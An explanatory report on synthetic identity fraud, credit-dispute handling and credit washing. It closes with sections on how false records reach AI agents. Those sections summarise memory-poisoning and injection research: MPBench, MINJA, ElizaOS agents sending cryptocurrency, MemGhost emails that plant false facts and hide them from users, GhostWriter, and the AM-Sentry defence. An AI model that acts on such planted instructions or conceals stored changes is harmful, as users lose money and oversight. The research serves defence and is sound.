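A false file can look normal by itself, so lenders catch more of them by comparing files. They look for many applications from the same device or internet address, several names with one Social Security number, and cards whose authorised users share neither a surname nor a city. The ring from the 2013 case kept 1,800 postal addresses for its 7,000 identities, or about one for every four. Someone with all 7,000 applications would have had a much better chance of noticing the shared addresses than someone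 reading only one, although many real families also have four members at one address.

This method works better with more data. The Federal Reserve interviewed one company that compares accounts across hundreds of financial institutions. An agent that works for one person can't make such comparisons, so it can't tell whether the account number on a landlord's bill also appeared on bills from 50 other "landlords" that week. The company that runs the agent might be able to tell, but only by comparing its users' private records.

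Criminals also learn to hide the links between false identities. SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) reports attacks through household internet connections that were missing from the major commercial lists of suspicious connections. The attackers were ordinary identity thieves, but the same method would make it harder to link synthetic identities by internet address.

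An invented person also tends to have a short history. Most adults have left records, such as a birth record or a driving licence, before they first apply for credit. A synthetic identity is more likely to appear first in a credit bureau's data. The Federal Reserve's examples include a 40-year-old whose credit file goes back six months, and a 50-year-old with a six-month-old email address and no active account more than five years old. Equifax lists contradictions that a bureau can find in its own data, such as a Social Security number that matches one consumer while the name and address match a file with a different number. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) reports TransUnion's finding that certain traits in public data can also help expose synthetic identities.

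Honest people sometimes have these features too. A 40-year-old who moved to the United States last year may have a credit file only six months old, and so may someone who has just left prison. The Social Security number is an equally weak sign. The Social Security Administration has assigned numbers at random since 2011, which makes invented numbers harder to spot. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities used numbers of this newer kind, but real children and recent immigrants have them too. For this reason, the Federal Reserve recommends looking at many features together.

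Machine learning is one way to detect synthetic identities. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its tool had flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests. That is an impressive improvement on missing 85% of them, but the Federal Reserve's account doesn't include a false positive rate or explain how the credit union knew which applicants were synthetic. The bureaus now sell similar tools. TransUnion launched a risk score for synthetic identities in October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*). The score is also meant to help lenders explain their refusals, which should be useful to real applicants it wrongly flags.

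### Asking the Social Security Administration

A more direct test is to check the applicant's details with the Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers. It launched an electronic service for this, known as eCBSV, in June 2020. With the applicant's consent, the lender sends the name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the agency compares them with its records. It answers yes if all three match and no if they don't, and adds a warning if the number's holder has died.

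Sam's application would fail because the number belongs to a child with a different name and birth date. If the criminal also used the child's real name and birth date, the details would match, but the lender would see that the applicant was five years old. The check works because the agency's records don't come from credit applications. Years of good payments on Sam's cards don't change those records.

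Lenders have used the service far less than the Social Security Administration (SSA) expected. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that SSA had projected 1.1 billion checks for fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2023 there were 76.8 million, most of them made by service providers for about 946 financial institutions. SSA's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* gives about 58 million for fiscal 2024. SentiLink analysed more than 236 million applications in half of 2025, so lenders probably put only a small share of all applications through the service.

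Price was one obstacle. The annual fee for seven million checks rose from $276,500 under the December 2019 schedule to $4.5 million in July 2023. Several companies told GAO that they had responded by checking only their riskier customers. The Social Security Administration then cut its fees by about 25%, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. Seven million checks now cost about $3.2 million. The smallest plan costs $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each for a lender that uses them all, according to the agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*.

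Lenders also struggled to interpret a "no" from the service, which could mean fraud, a typing error, or an applicant who had married and not yet told the Social Security Administration her new name. Ten of the 16 companies that GAO interviewed said this limited the service's usefulness. The Social Security Administration was reluctant to give more detail, partly because criminals might use it to adjust their applications until the details matched. In March 2025, after the audit, the agency's *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025) promised improvements, and the service now identifies which details don't match.

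Lenders are not allowed to pass this explanation on to the applicant. The rule makes it harder for criminals to learn from failed attempts, but also for honest people to correct mistakes. If the agency has an applicant's birth date wrong, the lender will know but can't tell her.

Lower prices and more detailed answers don't close the service's other gaps. Only financial institutions and firms acting for them can use it, and they can't check existing customers without new consent, so synthetic identities used to open accounts before 2020 may never be checked. A match also proves only that the three details belong together, so a thief who has stolen all three from a real adult will pass.

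In 2020, experts told the Federal Reserve that they expected criminals to shift to ordinary identity theft for this reason. SentiLink's data fit that prediction. Its estimate of the share of applications from synthetic identities fell from 1% to 0.75% during the second half of 2024 (SentiLink, 2025), and to 0.48% by the end of 2025. The identity theft rate it reported for the first half of 2026 was higher than in any of its earlier reports. But so few applications go through eCBSV that lenders' other checks may explain more of the fall in synthetic identities, and identity theft may have grown for separate reasons.

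### Recent estimates of numbers and losses

SentiLink probably has the most useful figures on the share of applicants who are synthetic. The average was 0.58% in the second half of 2025. SentiLink reports a decline in the first half of 2026, though the rate was still within the 0.5% to 0.9% range in its earlier reports. The company calculates the rate from the probability of fraud that its model assigns to each application, so its estimates depend on that model, as ID Analytics' estimate seems to have depended on its own. SentiLink's figures count attempts to open accounts, some of which lenders presumably reject.

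LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells fraud detection, appears to have found the opposite. It found that 11% of frauds in 2025 involved a synthetic identity, an eightfold increase worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026). The share was 1.4% a year earlier, according to the company's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Risk*.

SentiLink estimates synthetic identities as a share of all applications, while LexisNexis estimates them as a share of reported fraud around the world. The 11% is plausible. In SentiLink's data for late 2025, synthetic identities made up 0.58% of applications and identity theft 5.61%, so synthetic identities were about 9% of the two combined. The eightfold rise in one year is more doubtful. It could reflect a real change in some countries, but companies may also have started labeling cases as synthetic that they used to call something else.

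Estimates of losses vary even more. TransUnion's *What Is Synthetic Identity Fraud* puts American lenders' exposure at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, up 3%, across credit cards, store cards, car loans and personal loans. Banking Exchange's *Lenders Increasingly Targeted by Fake Identity Scams* explains that exposure is the total lenders could lose, by TransUnion's own formula, not what they did lose. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) notes that its estimates don't cover every kind of credit, so the true exposure may be larger.

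The research firm Datos Insights estimated losses instead, in a study with Mitek, which sells identity checks. According to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*, the study put losses on unsecured credit in the United States at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, or about 10% growth a year. The researchers also estimate a baseline increase of roughly 16% a year, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless it describes the future or a wider range of fraud.

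Nobody has a reliable total for losses, and older estimates are further apart. GAO mentions a study that put losses at $20 billion in 2020, 11 times what Datos found for the same year. Datos counted only unsecured credit, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. GAO also says that financial institutions reported $182 million of suspicious activity involving synthetic identities to the Treasury Department in 2021. That figure surely understates losses, since it excludes every case that a lender mistook for an ordinary bad debt.

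### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good check will flag many honest people if few applicants are synthetic. Suppose 0.5% of 1,000,000 credit applicants, or 5,000, are synthetic. That rate is close to SentiLink's recent estimates, but the other numbers are illustrative. A check with a recall of 10%, about what ID Analytics' estimate implies for the older models, catches 500 of the 5,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 honest applicants. Of the 10,450 applicants it flags, 500 are synthetic, a precision of about 5%.

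A lender might replace this check with one that catches 90%. The table shows the effects of this change and of a lower false positive rate.

| Recall | False positive rate | Synthetic applicants flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 500 | 9,950 | 5% |
| 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 500 | 995 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |

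Catching nine times as many synthetic identities raises precision to only 31%, because the number of honest people flagged stays the same. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its original level raises precision slightly more, even if the check still misses 90% of synthetic identities. A vendor that advertises only its recall therefore omits the false positive rate, which matters most to honest applicants.

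Flagging suspected synthetic identities can save a lender money even with low precision. The consulting firm Auriemma estimated that lenders lost an average of more than $15,000 per synthetic identity in 2016. With a precision of 5%, the lender flags about 20 honest applicants for each synthetic one, so flagging saves money as long as each false alarm costs the lender less than about $750. But this calculation counts only the lender's losses. An honest applicant who is refused a car loan may have trouble getting to work.

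The harm to honest applicants depends mostly on what the lender does next. A precision of 31% is terrible if the lender refuses everyone with a flag, but it may be fine if the lender uses the flag to decide whom to check with the Social Security Administration. Suppose the lender sends all 14,450 people in the table's second row through eCBSV, and 95% of the synthetic identities fail to match, along with 3% of the honest applicants. The people who fail would include 4,275 synthetic identities and about 300 honest applicants, for a precision of 93%. The lender would need the agency's plan for up to 75,000 checks a year, which costs $37,125, or about $2.57 for each person checked. Together, the two checks would catch more than 85% of the original 5,000 synthetic identities.

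The calculation assumes that honest people who fail the first check are no more likely than others to fail the second, which may be false. A recent immigrant could fail the first because her credit file is short, and the second because the agency spells her name differently. If 20% of the honest applicants who reach the second check fail it, almost 2,000 honest applicants fail both checks and precision falls to 68%.

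An agent that uses two checks can run into the same problem. When a tenant moves house, her first payment to the new landlord will look unusual next to her past transactions, and the landlord's name won't appear in her saved notes. The legitimate payment fails both checks because the landlord is new.

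## What happens when someone disputes a credit record?

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person who finds a false record in a credit file can dispute it, and the bureau must investigate and report the result. In practice, the bureau usually passes the claim to the furnisher that reported the item and accepts the furnisher's answer.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to get a $240,000 student loan off her credit reports, according to ProPublica. The loan had cut her score by about 85 points. She sent the three large bureaus documents showing that the debt was her ex-husband's, and all three answered that they had verified it as hers.

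### From a letter to a code

A consumer can dispute an item by post, phone or the bureau's website, and can attach documents such as a letter from the lender. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to also contact the furnisher, which has its own duty to investigate.

The bureau then reduces the claim to a code. It sends most disputes about debts through e-OSCAR, a computer system that Equifax and three other bureaus own. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes the exchange. Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

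The form that goes to the furnisher has one or two numeric codes for the general nature of the dispute, sometimes a line of text, and any documents the consumer sent. Suppose a man writes two pages explaining that his bank confirmed he had closed his card, then charged him a $95 annual fee and reported it as unpaid. The code might tell the bank only that he disputes the balance. The bank then confirms that its records show $95, but the man was disputing whether it should have charged the fee.

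The CFPB found that Equifax's procedures encouraged its staff to pick from a few common, generic codes. People who used the website had even less choice, because its ready-made descriptions covered less than a quarter of the codes. When Equifax added text, it was sometimes "cryptic or garbled".

A consumer's supporting documents could explain what a vague dispute code left out, but the credit bureaus began forwarding them to lenders only around 2013. According to the FTC, a new version of e-OSCAR then gave lenders access to the documents and required lenders to look at them before responding.

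### What "verified" means

The furnisher looks up the account and sends back a two-digit code instructing the bureau to keep, change or delete the item. The furnisher can add corrected account data but has no way to explain what it checked. The CFPB found that in the vast majority of disputes, Equifax carried out the furnisher's response without any review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

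The bureau normally has 30 days to finish its investigation. It can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends further relevant information during that time, and it has 45 days if the dispute follows a free annual report. If the furnisher finds the item wrong or can't verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. Otherwise the item stays, and the bureau tells the consumer that the furnisher has verified it.

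"Verified" may mean only that the furnisher's database still contains the entry that it sent to the bureau. Whether such a check can find an error depends on where the error arose:

| Cause of the error | What the furnisher's database shows | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau's copy has the wrong balance | The right balance | Change |
| The bureau put a son's loan in his father's file | A borrower with another birth date | Delete, if the furnisher compares birth dates |
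| The furnisher credited a payment to the wrong account | The same missing payment | Verified |
| A thief borrowed in the victim's name | The victim's name and number | Verified |

In the last two rows, the furnisher checks the error against the records it came from, so a match doesn't show that the information is correct. Finding the error requires other evidence, such as the bank transfer that shows the payment or the signature on the loan application.

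In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a US federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a bank whose staff had checked a dispute against the bank's computer records without consulting the original application. But finding an application takes much longer than checking a computer record. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. If those workers had handled every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

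Cost doesn't explain every failure. Equifax used an outside company to check disputed bankruptcies, and until February 2023 it generally didn't send that company the consumer's documents. The federal courts sell cheap online access to their bankruptcy records, but Equifax's policies didn't provide for staff to check them, even when a consumer's documents contradicted the outside company's answer.

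### Unresolved disputes in the FTC study

About a year after the disputes in the FTC's accuracy study, the researchers tried to phone the 179 participants who still had at least one disputed item unchanged, and reached 121. Of these, 37 (31%) now accepted the record as correct. The other 84 (69%) still believed at least one item was wrong.

The researchers didn't reach 58 people, whose answers could change these shares. If all of them had come to accept the record, the share who accepted it would rise to 53%, and if none had, it would fall to 21%. Even under the assumption most favorable to the bureaus, nearly half of the people with unresolved disputes still disagreed with them.

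The interviews also show that people sometimes dispute true records in good faith. The researchers reached 51 of the 78 people who had said a tradeline wasn't theirs, and 14 of the 51 now thought it was, or might be. That is 27% of those who answered, though the FTC reports 18% because it divides by all 78. Some had forgotten that they were co-signers or authorised users on somebody else's account. The researchers didn't ask about debts in collection, which are harder to recognise because the entry often doesn't name the original lender.

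Of the 84 people who still disagreed, 38 had continued their dispute or meant to, 42 were giving up and four were undecided. The 42 who were giving up had 93 disputes between them. They said they were dropping 40% of these because the error wasn't important or didn't interest them, 23% because they had no time, and 10% because they saw little hope of a change. They thought the record might be correct in only 3%, so a bureau that took their silence as agreement would nearly always have been wrong.

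Many people also didn't know why they had lost their disputes. Of the 121, 49 said the bureau never told them the result. Another 56 remembered getting a notice, but only about half of them remembered an explanation. Some people may have forgotten a letter after a year, and the FTC suggests that some may have thrown theirs away as junk mail. Still, someone who doesn't know why a bureau rejected a claim can't tell what further evidence to send.

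### Deleted items that come back

A bureau can delete an item and receive it again the next month, because the furnisher's database still contains it. The industry calls the return of a deleted item "reinsertion." Congress tightened the law in 1996, so a furnisher must now delete, correct or permanently stop reporting information it finds inaccurate after a dispute. The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then tell the consumer in writing within five business days, identify the furnisher, and explain that the consumer can add a statement of disagreement to the file.

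To see whether these rules worked, the FTC's researchers fetched new reports for 202 people whose files the bureaus had changed a year earlier. They found two reinsertions (1% of the people and 0.2% of the 864 changed items). One man had gotten a $487 debt removed. It came back as $817, and his credit score lost the 31 points it had gained. He told the researchers that disputing it again would be a waste of time. The other case was an unpaid telecom account that returned as a debt in collection. Neither person remembered getting the required notice.

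The 1% is based on only two cases, so the data would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.5%. In an earlier GAO survey, from 2005, 13% of people who said they had gotten negative information removed said it had come back. Respondents relied on memory, and some may have mistaken a new debt for an old one. The survey also covered every dispute they had ever made, while the FTC checked only once. The FTC's figure is more trustworthy, but it could miss items that returned after that check.

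The telecom case shows how a deleted item can reappear despite a bureau's safeguards. When a company sells an unpaid debt or hands it to a collector, the collector may report the debt under its own name. If the bureau blocks the old item only when it comes from the old furnisher, the collector's version looks like a new debt. In its current lawsuit against Experian, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB alleges that the company didn't adequately match new tradelines with deleted ones when the new ones came from a different furnisher. To prevent reinsertion, a bureau has to keep enough detail about a deleted debt to recognise it when another company reports it.

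### The cases against Equifax and Experian

The CFPB acted against both companies in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. It fined Equifax $15 million and ordered the company to change how it handled disputes. Besides the problems with codes and documents, the CFPB found that Equifax was bad at recognising its own failures. If a consumer disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no good way to distinguish nuisance disputes from those prompted by a failed review. If an item had been corrected and then became wrong again, Equifax didn't tell the furnisher about the earlier dispute, though that dispute was probably the best evidence available.

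ProPublica reports that Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that.

The CFPB's case against Experian is still in court. The CFPB alleges that Experian routinely forwarded disputes to furnishers and followed their answers, despite having evidence that some furnishers were unreliable. According to the complaint, as quoted by Fortune, Experian accepted answers that were "improbable or illogical on their face". Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

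After the administration changed, the CFPB asked to pause the case, but the judge refused in March 2025, Law360 reported. The court dismissed some claims that year because the CFPB had brought them too late, then let a revised complaint proceed in October. In January 2026 it struck out some of Experian's defences. By the summer the two sides were still exchanging evidence. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the CFPB dropped six other cases under credit reporting law while continuing this one. According to ProPublica, the agency had also approved an action similar to the Equifax one against TransUnion in July 2024, but never brought it.

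### Credit washing

People can also use disputes to remove true records. In credit washing, a borrower falsely claims that a thief opened an account so that a credit bureau will delete the record of a real debt. Borrowers do this themselves or pay a credit repair firm to do it.

Identity theft claims are attractive for this purpose because bureaus handle them faster than ordinary disputes. A victim sends the bureau proof of identity, a list of the fraudulent items and an identity theft report (a formal report to a law enforcement agency). The bureau must then normally block the items within four business days, and it doesn't have to wait for the furnisher to investigate. Someone who really spent $12,000 on two cards can file such a report, wait for the debts to disappear, and apply for a car loan with a better score. Lying in the report is a crime, and the bureau can restore the items if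 it discovers the lie, but the borrower may already have bought the car.

In credit washing, the false claim of identity theft is a planted record, and the borrower's credit file then omits a true debt. The next lender sees an applicant with few debts, much as it would with a well-prepared synthetic identity, but this applicant is a real person. Identity checks are therefore little help, because the name, birth date and Social Security number are the borrower's own.

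The history of the account is more useful. If payments on the card bill came from the claimant's own bank account for two years, it is hard to believe that a thief was responsible. Deliveries to the claimant's home also weaken the claim, though a relative in the house could explain them. These checks take longer than four days and usually need the lender's help.

Slower blocking would hurt real victims, who may be unable to rent a home or get a loan while the thief's debts are in their files. The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes failed to block such items on time. Bureaus can also harm lenders by accepting false claims of identity theft, and a stricter rule against either error leads to more of the other.

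### Copied and AI-written disputes

Credit repair firms often send the same letter for many customers. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) compared the text of 3.8 million published complaints to the CFPB. Three out of five from 2025 matched another complaint word for word, and a quarter of all the complaints came from 204 letters. McKenna, a fraud blogger, prepared the report with an AI model. The figures cover complaints to the CFPB, not disputes sent to the credit bureaus, though many people use the two for the same purpose.

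Copied wording doesn't show that a claim is false. The FTC publishes a sample dispute letter, and the helpers in its accuracy study wrote letters in a similar form. A filter that rejected standard wording might have thrown out those letters, yet the bureaus changed something on the credit reports of 79% of the people who sent them. The 204 letters are good evidence of mass production, but someone would have to check the debts to find out how many of the claims were baseless.

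Matching text will also become less useful, because a language model can easily word every letter differently. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites Sang and Bae's finding that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to write complaints, and that AI-assisted complaints are more likely to win relief. This may be because clear letters help reviewers see what went wrong, which would benefit people who write poorly. But if reviewers are simply swayed by fluent writing, ChatGPT will help credit washers just as much.

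Government offices have similar trouble. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In 87% of them, people used language models to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. The paper includes only cases where someone had already blamed AI, so it can't establish how much of the increase AI caused.

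Fees and other obstacles can quickly reduce such a surge, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that these most burden poorer people and those less used to computers. They recommend digital identity checks, which make it possible to limit how many requests each person sends. For credit disputes, these checks would stop a firm from writing in the names of people who never hired it, but wouldn't stop people from lying in their own names.

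It can also shut out honest people. Sheppard sent her last dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she wasn't responsible for the debt. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

### Weak review or baseless claims?

Consumer advocates think that disputes fail mainly because the bureaus don't investigate them properly. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that the bureaus "want to do as little as possible" and try harder only when a lawsuit or a regulator makes them. The industry blames the disputes themselves. Mullins, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that 95% to 98% of complaints to the CFPB come from credit repair firms, and that firms are getting true debts "erased for a fee".

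Even if that percentage is right, it describes who sent the complaints, and people with real errors hire credit repair firms too. The law allows others to complain on a consumer's behalf if they have permission and disclose their role. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for spotting outside firms were too broad and led the bureaus to dismiss legitimate complaints.

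The share of disputes that succeed can't settle the argument. Let g be the share of disputes that are genuine, r the share of genuine disputes that lead to a correction, and f the share of baseless disputes that lead to a change anyway. Then

share that succeed = gr + (1 − g)f.

If a bureau changes 200 files after 1,000 disputes, it may have corrected all of 200 genuine disputes or only a quarter of 800. In both cases 20% of disputes led to a change, and outsiders usually can't tell which is closer to the truth.

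The FTC study allows a rough estimate of r for people who did not use a credit repair firm. The bureaus changed 864 of the 1,561 disputed items whose outcome was known, leaving 697 unchanged. In later interviews, participants still disagreed with about 65% of the refusals. If they were right, around 450 of the unchanged items were false, and the bureaus had fixed about two-thirds of the false items in dispute. This estimate relies on participants' judgment of the refusals and assumes that every change was justified, so it could be much too high or too low. But it suggests that reviews were missing many real errors in 2011, long before the current surge in complaints.

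Baseless claims alone also don't seem to explain Experian's recent drop in relief for consumers. ProPublica found that the company resolved nearly 20% of complaints to the CFPB in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate fell by about half between the summer and October of 2025, while Equifax, now under its consent order, had no similar decline. Total complaints to the agency roughly doubled in 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). If Experian's complaints also doubled and every additional one was baseless, its rate would have fallen only to about 10%.

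So Experian probably changed how it handles complaints or how it applies the CFPB's categories, which companies have used inconsistently. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to another internal channel. The public figures may therefore leave out some corrections.

The industry is right that mass-produced claims use up reviewers' time, and the advocates can't show that most of the recent complaints are genuine. But the advocates have better evidence about the quality of review. Equifax failed to read documents that people had sent, which would have been a failure no matter how many baseless claims there were.

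### Standards of evidence

Equifax's rules about evidence mostly concerned the form of a document. It generally had to show the consumer's name and address, the full account number and, for some sources, a letterhead. Many genuine letters show only part of an account number. Equifax didn't publish these rules or tell people when or why their documents had failed, and its staff never looked at most of the documents that came in online. Rules like these may favour a careful forger, who can add a letterhead and a full account number, over an honest person with an ordinary letter from the bank.

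A better standard would be based on what a document proves and whether its author had a way of knowing it, and it would apply to furnishers too. At present, a consumer may need several documents to win a dispute, while the lender only has to send a two-digit code. Requiring the lender to produce the loan application or payment history would expose more errors like Sheppard's and more false claims of theft. But lenders lose old paperwork, so some true debts would disappear from credit records because nobody could prove them.

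The standard could also depend on how hard a change is to undo. A bureau could hide an account for a few weeks based on a sworn statement, but delete it permanently only after comparing both sides' evidence. Real victims would still get quick relief, and credit washers would have less time to borrow, especially if lenders could see that a dispute was open.

AI agents need such standards too, because anyone who can correct a record can also falsify it. The rent bill with a new account number is in effect a correction, since the agent would have to replace the number it used last month. An agent that accepts every plausible correction will pay the thief, but rejecting them all would mean still paying an account after the landlord has closed it. Asking the user isn't always enough, because users can make mistakes, like the 14 people who only later recognised accounts as their own. The tenant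 should check the new account number by calling the landlord on a phone number she had before the bill arrived.

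## How can false records reach an AI agent?

A false record can mislead an agent only if the agent reads it, and some of the sources an agent reads are much easier to write to than others. The thief with the new account number had to break into the landlord's email. A stranger could more easily email the tenant directly, publish a web page that her agent might read, or send her a one-dollar payment with a message attached.

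| Route | Who can write there | What the agent later sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and credit data | Banks, shops, lenders and collectors, and the aggregator or bureau that handles their data | An ordinary entry in a trusted feed |
| Payment references and similar text fields | Anyone who can send the user a payment or an invitation | A stranger's words inside a genuine entry |
| Emails and documents | Anyone who knows the user's address or can share a file | The text and the sender's stated name |
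| Web pages | The site's owner, and often people who comment there | The page's text, or a saved note about it |
| Tool results | The company that runs the tool, and whoever supplied its data | An answer to the agent's own question |
| Shared memory | Every user of the agent | An earlier conversation, perhaps with somebody else |
| The agent's own summaries | The agent, using text from any other route | A short note in its own words, often without a source |

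Errors in bank and credit data, such as misfiled loans and wrongly guessed merchants, reach the agent without any attacker.

A payment reference can lead an agent to save a false record even when the bank's entry is correct. If a stranger sends the user a dollar and types "salary" in the message field, an agent that sorts income by such words may save a false note about the user's job. It is unclear how often this would work, because the aggregator may remove the message when it cleans up the description, and the main experiments have used emails, documents and web pages instead of bank feeds.

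### How an agent turns text into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to save what it reads. The text may include an instruction to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may be to keep whatever seems relevant, which leaves the judgment to the model. When a conversation ends or grows too long, the agent may save a summary of it. Some agents also save the steps of a finished task as a procedure to reuse.

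An AI agent's summary can repeat a false claim but drop its source. If three documents by the same person give a false account number, the agent may keep the number in its summary because it appears in all three. When the agent reads the summary in a later session, it finds the number in its own words, with nothing to show that one person wrote all three documents.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases. Each case plants an item in something the agent reads for a task, such as a file, an email or a web page. After the task, another language model checks whether the item is in the agent's memory. The researchers then raise a related subject in a new session to see whether the item affects what the agent does. They tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

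They measured later use only for items that had reached memory. Multiplying their two rates gives the share of all attempts that reached memory and then had an effect:

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| A request that takes effect when the user says yes to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
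| A claim repeated until it gets into the summary | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| A plausible false statement | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| A made-up account of an earlier success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A harmful step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |

Hermes and OpenClaw ran the same model, so the large differences between them probably come from the software around it. Hermes saves notes more freely and gives them to the model at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a note only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes's design lets in more false records, though many people would prefer it because an agent that remembers things without prompting is more useful.

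The test conditions may have made both agents look safer than they are. The researchers pasted text from emails, web pages and the workplace chat service Slack into the prompt with a label marking it as untrusted. An agent's real tools may not add such a label.

### Memory shared with other users

Early research on memory poisoning often assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, needed only ordinary queries. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent stores its own answers to these queries as poisoned records and retrieves them later. The attack threatens other people only if they share the agent's memory. An attacker would need someone's password to try it on their personal assistant, but a bank's customer-service agent that learned from every customer's conversations could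 be exposed.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, showed how false memories can cause problems when an agent holds money. They studied ElizaOS, software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS gave each agent a single memory, shared across all its users and platforms.

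The researchers sent an agent a message on Discord, a chat service, that included a made-up conversation. The agent replied only to the harmless question at the end but stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked it to transfer some cryptocurrency, the agent sent test currency to the researchers' address. In a separate experiment without false memories, an agent sent a small amount of real cryptocurrency because a reply on X asked for it.

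Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks. On the trading tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the attacker's instructions less than 1% of the time when they appeared in data it had retrieved, but 74% of the time when they appeared in its memory. The researchers supplied the false memories directly, so the 74% doesn't reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to plant them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Training a smaller model on examples of such attacks cut its failure rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, though the researchers tested it only on one-step tasks.

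### False memories by email

An attacker can target an agent's memory without sharing it, by emailing the agent's user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* introduces MemGhost, which does this with a single email. To succeed, the email must get a false fact or preference into the agent's memory, keep the agent from revealing this in its reply to the user, and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. One of the false facts was that the user's daily limit on Zelle, an American payment service, had risen to $10,000.

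When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the rates were 75% and 48.2%. Simple emails that asked the agent to quietly save the false fact never succeeded against either model.

These rates partly reflect how the researchers chose their cases. They put 200 candidate false memories directly into OpenClaw and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. This is a sensible way to test delivery, but 87.5% isn't the chance that any given false memory would do harm. If the discarded memories would also have failed by email, the rate across all 200 would be about 47%. The experiment also started with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter could not have stopped it.

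An agent can't easily tell who sent an email. The mail interfaces agents use typically pass on the name in the "From" line, but not the technical data that helps show whether the message really came from that sender. In one run, a fake email looked like a note from the user to himself. The agent saved the email's contents to the user's profile and didn't mention the email in its summary.

Asking the agent what it had checked and done cut MemGhost's success rate against OpenClaw from 75% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's reply revealed the attack. But OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the reply and then delete the entry. With Sonnet 4.6, the attack still succeeded in 23.2% of cases.

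*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested a similar attack, GhostWriter, on simulated office assistants. The attack used emails and calendar invitations to plant items in the assistants' memory, and was tested in 16 scenarios with five memory systems and four models. About 98% of the planted items got into memory, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time. In one example, an email reports that a colleague's email address has changed, and the agent later sends messages meant for that colleague to the attacker. This is much like the rent bill, with an email address in place of the account number.

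The 98% is less concerning because these systems save nearly everything they receive, and a saved copy of a false email is still an accurate record of what the email said. The harm comes when the agent treats the contents as fact, which makes the 60% more important. That rate was lowest, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, for ExpeL, a memory system that treats saved items as examples of past work instead of established facts.

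### What GhostWriter's defence costs

Torres and colleagues also propose a defence, AM-Sentry, which checks items before the agent saves them and can check them again when the agent retrieves them. In the strictest version, a language model scores each item on seven criteria, including its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts other memories. With three of the four models tested, this cut the share of planted items that got into memory to an average of 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 77% still got in. Adding the check on retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% for the other three models and about 20% for Llama.

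To measure how much the stricter settings hurt performance, the researchers used questions and tasks about a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. With one memory system, the score for how closely the agent's answers matched the reference answers typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04. It fell more with Llama because Llama also rejected many legitimate items.

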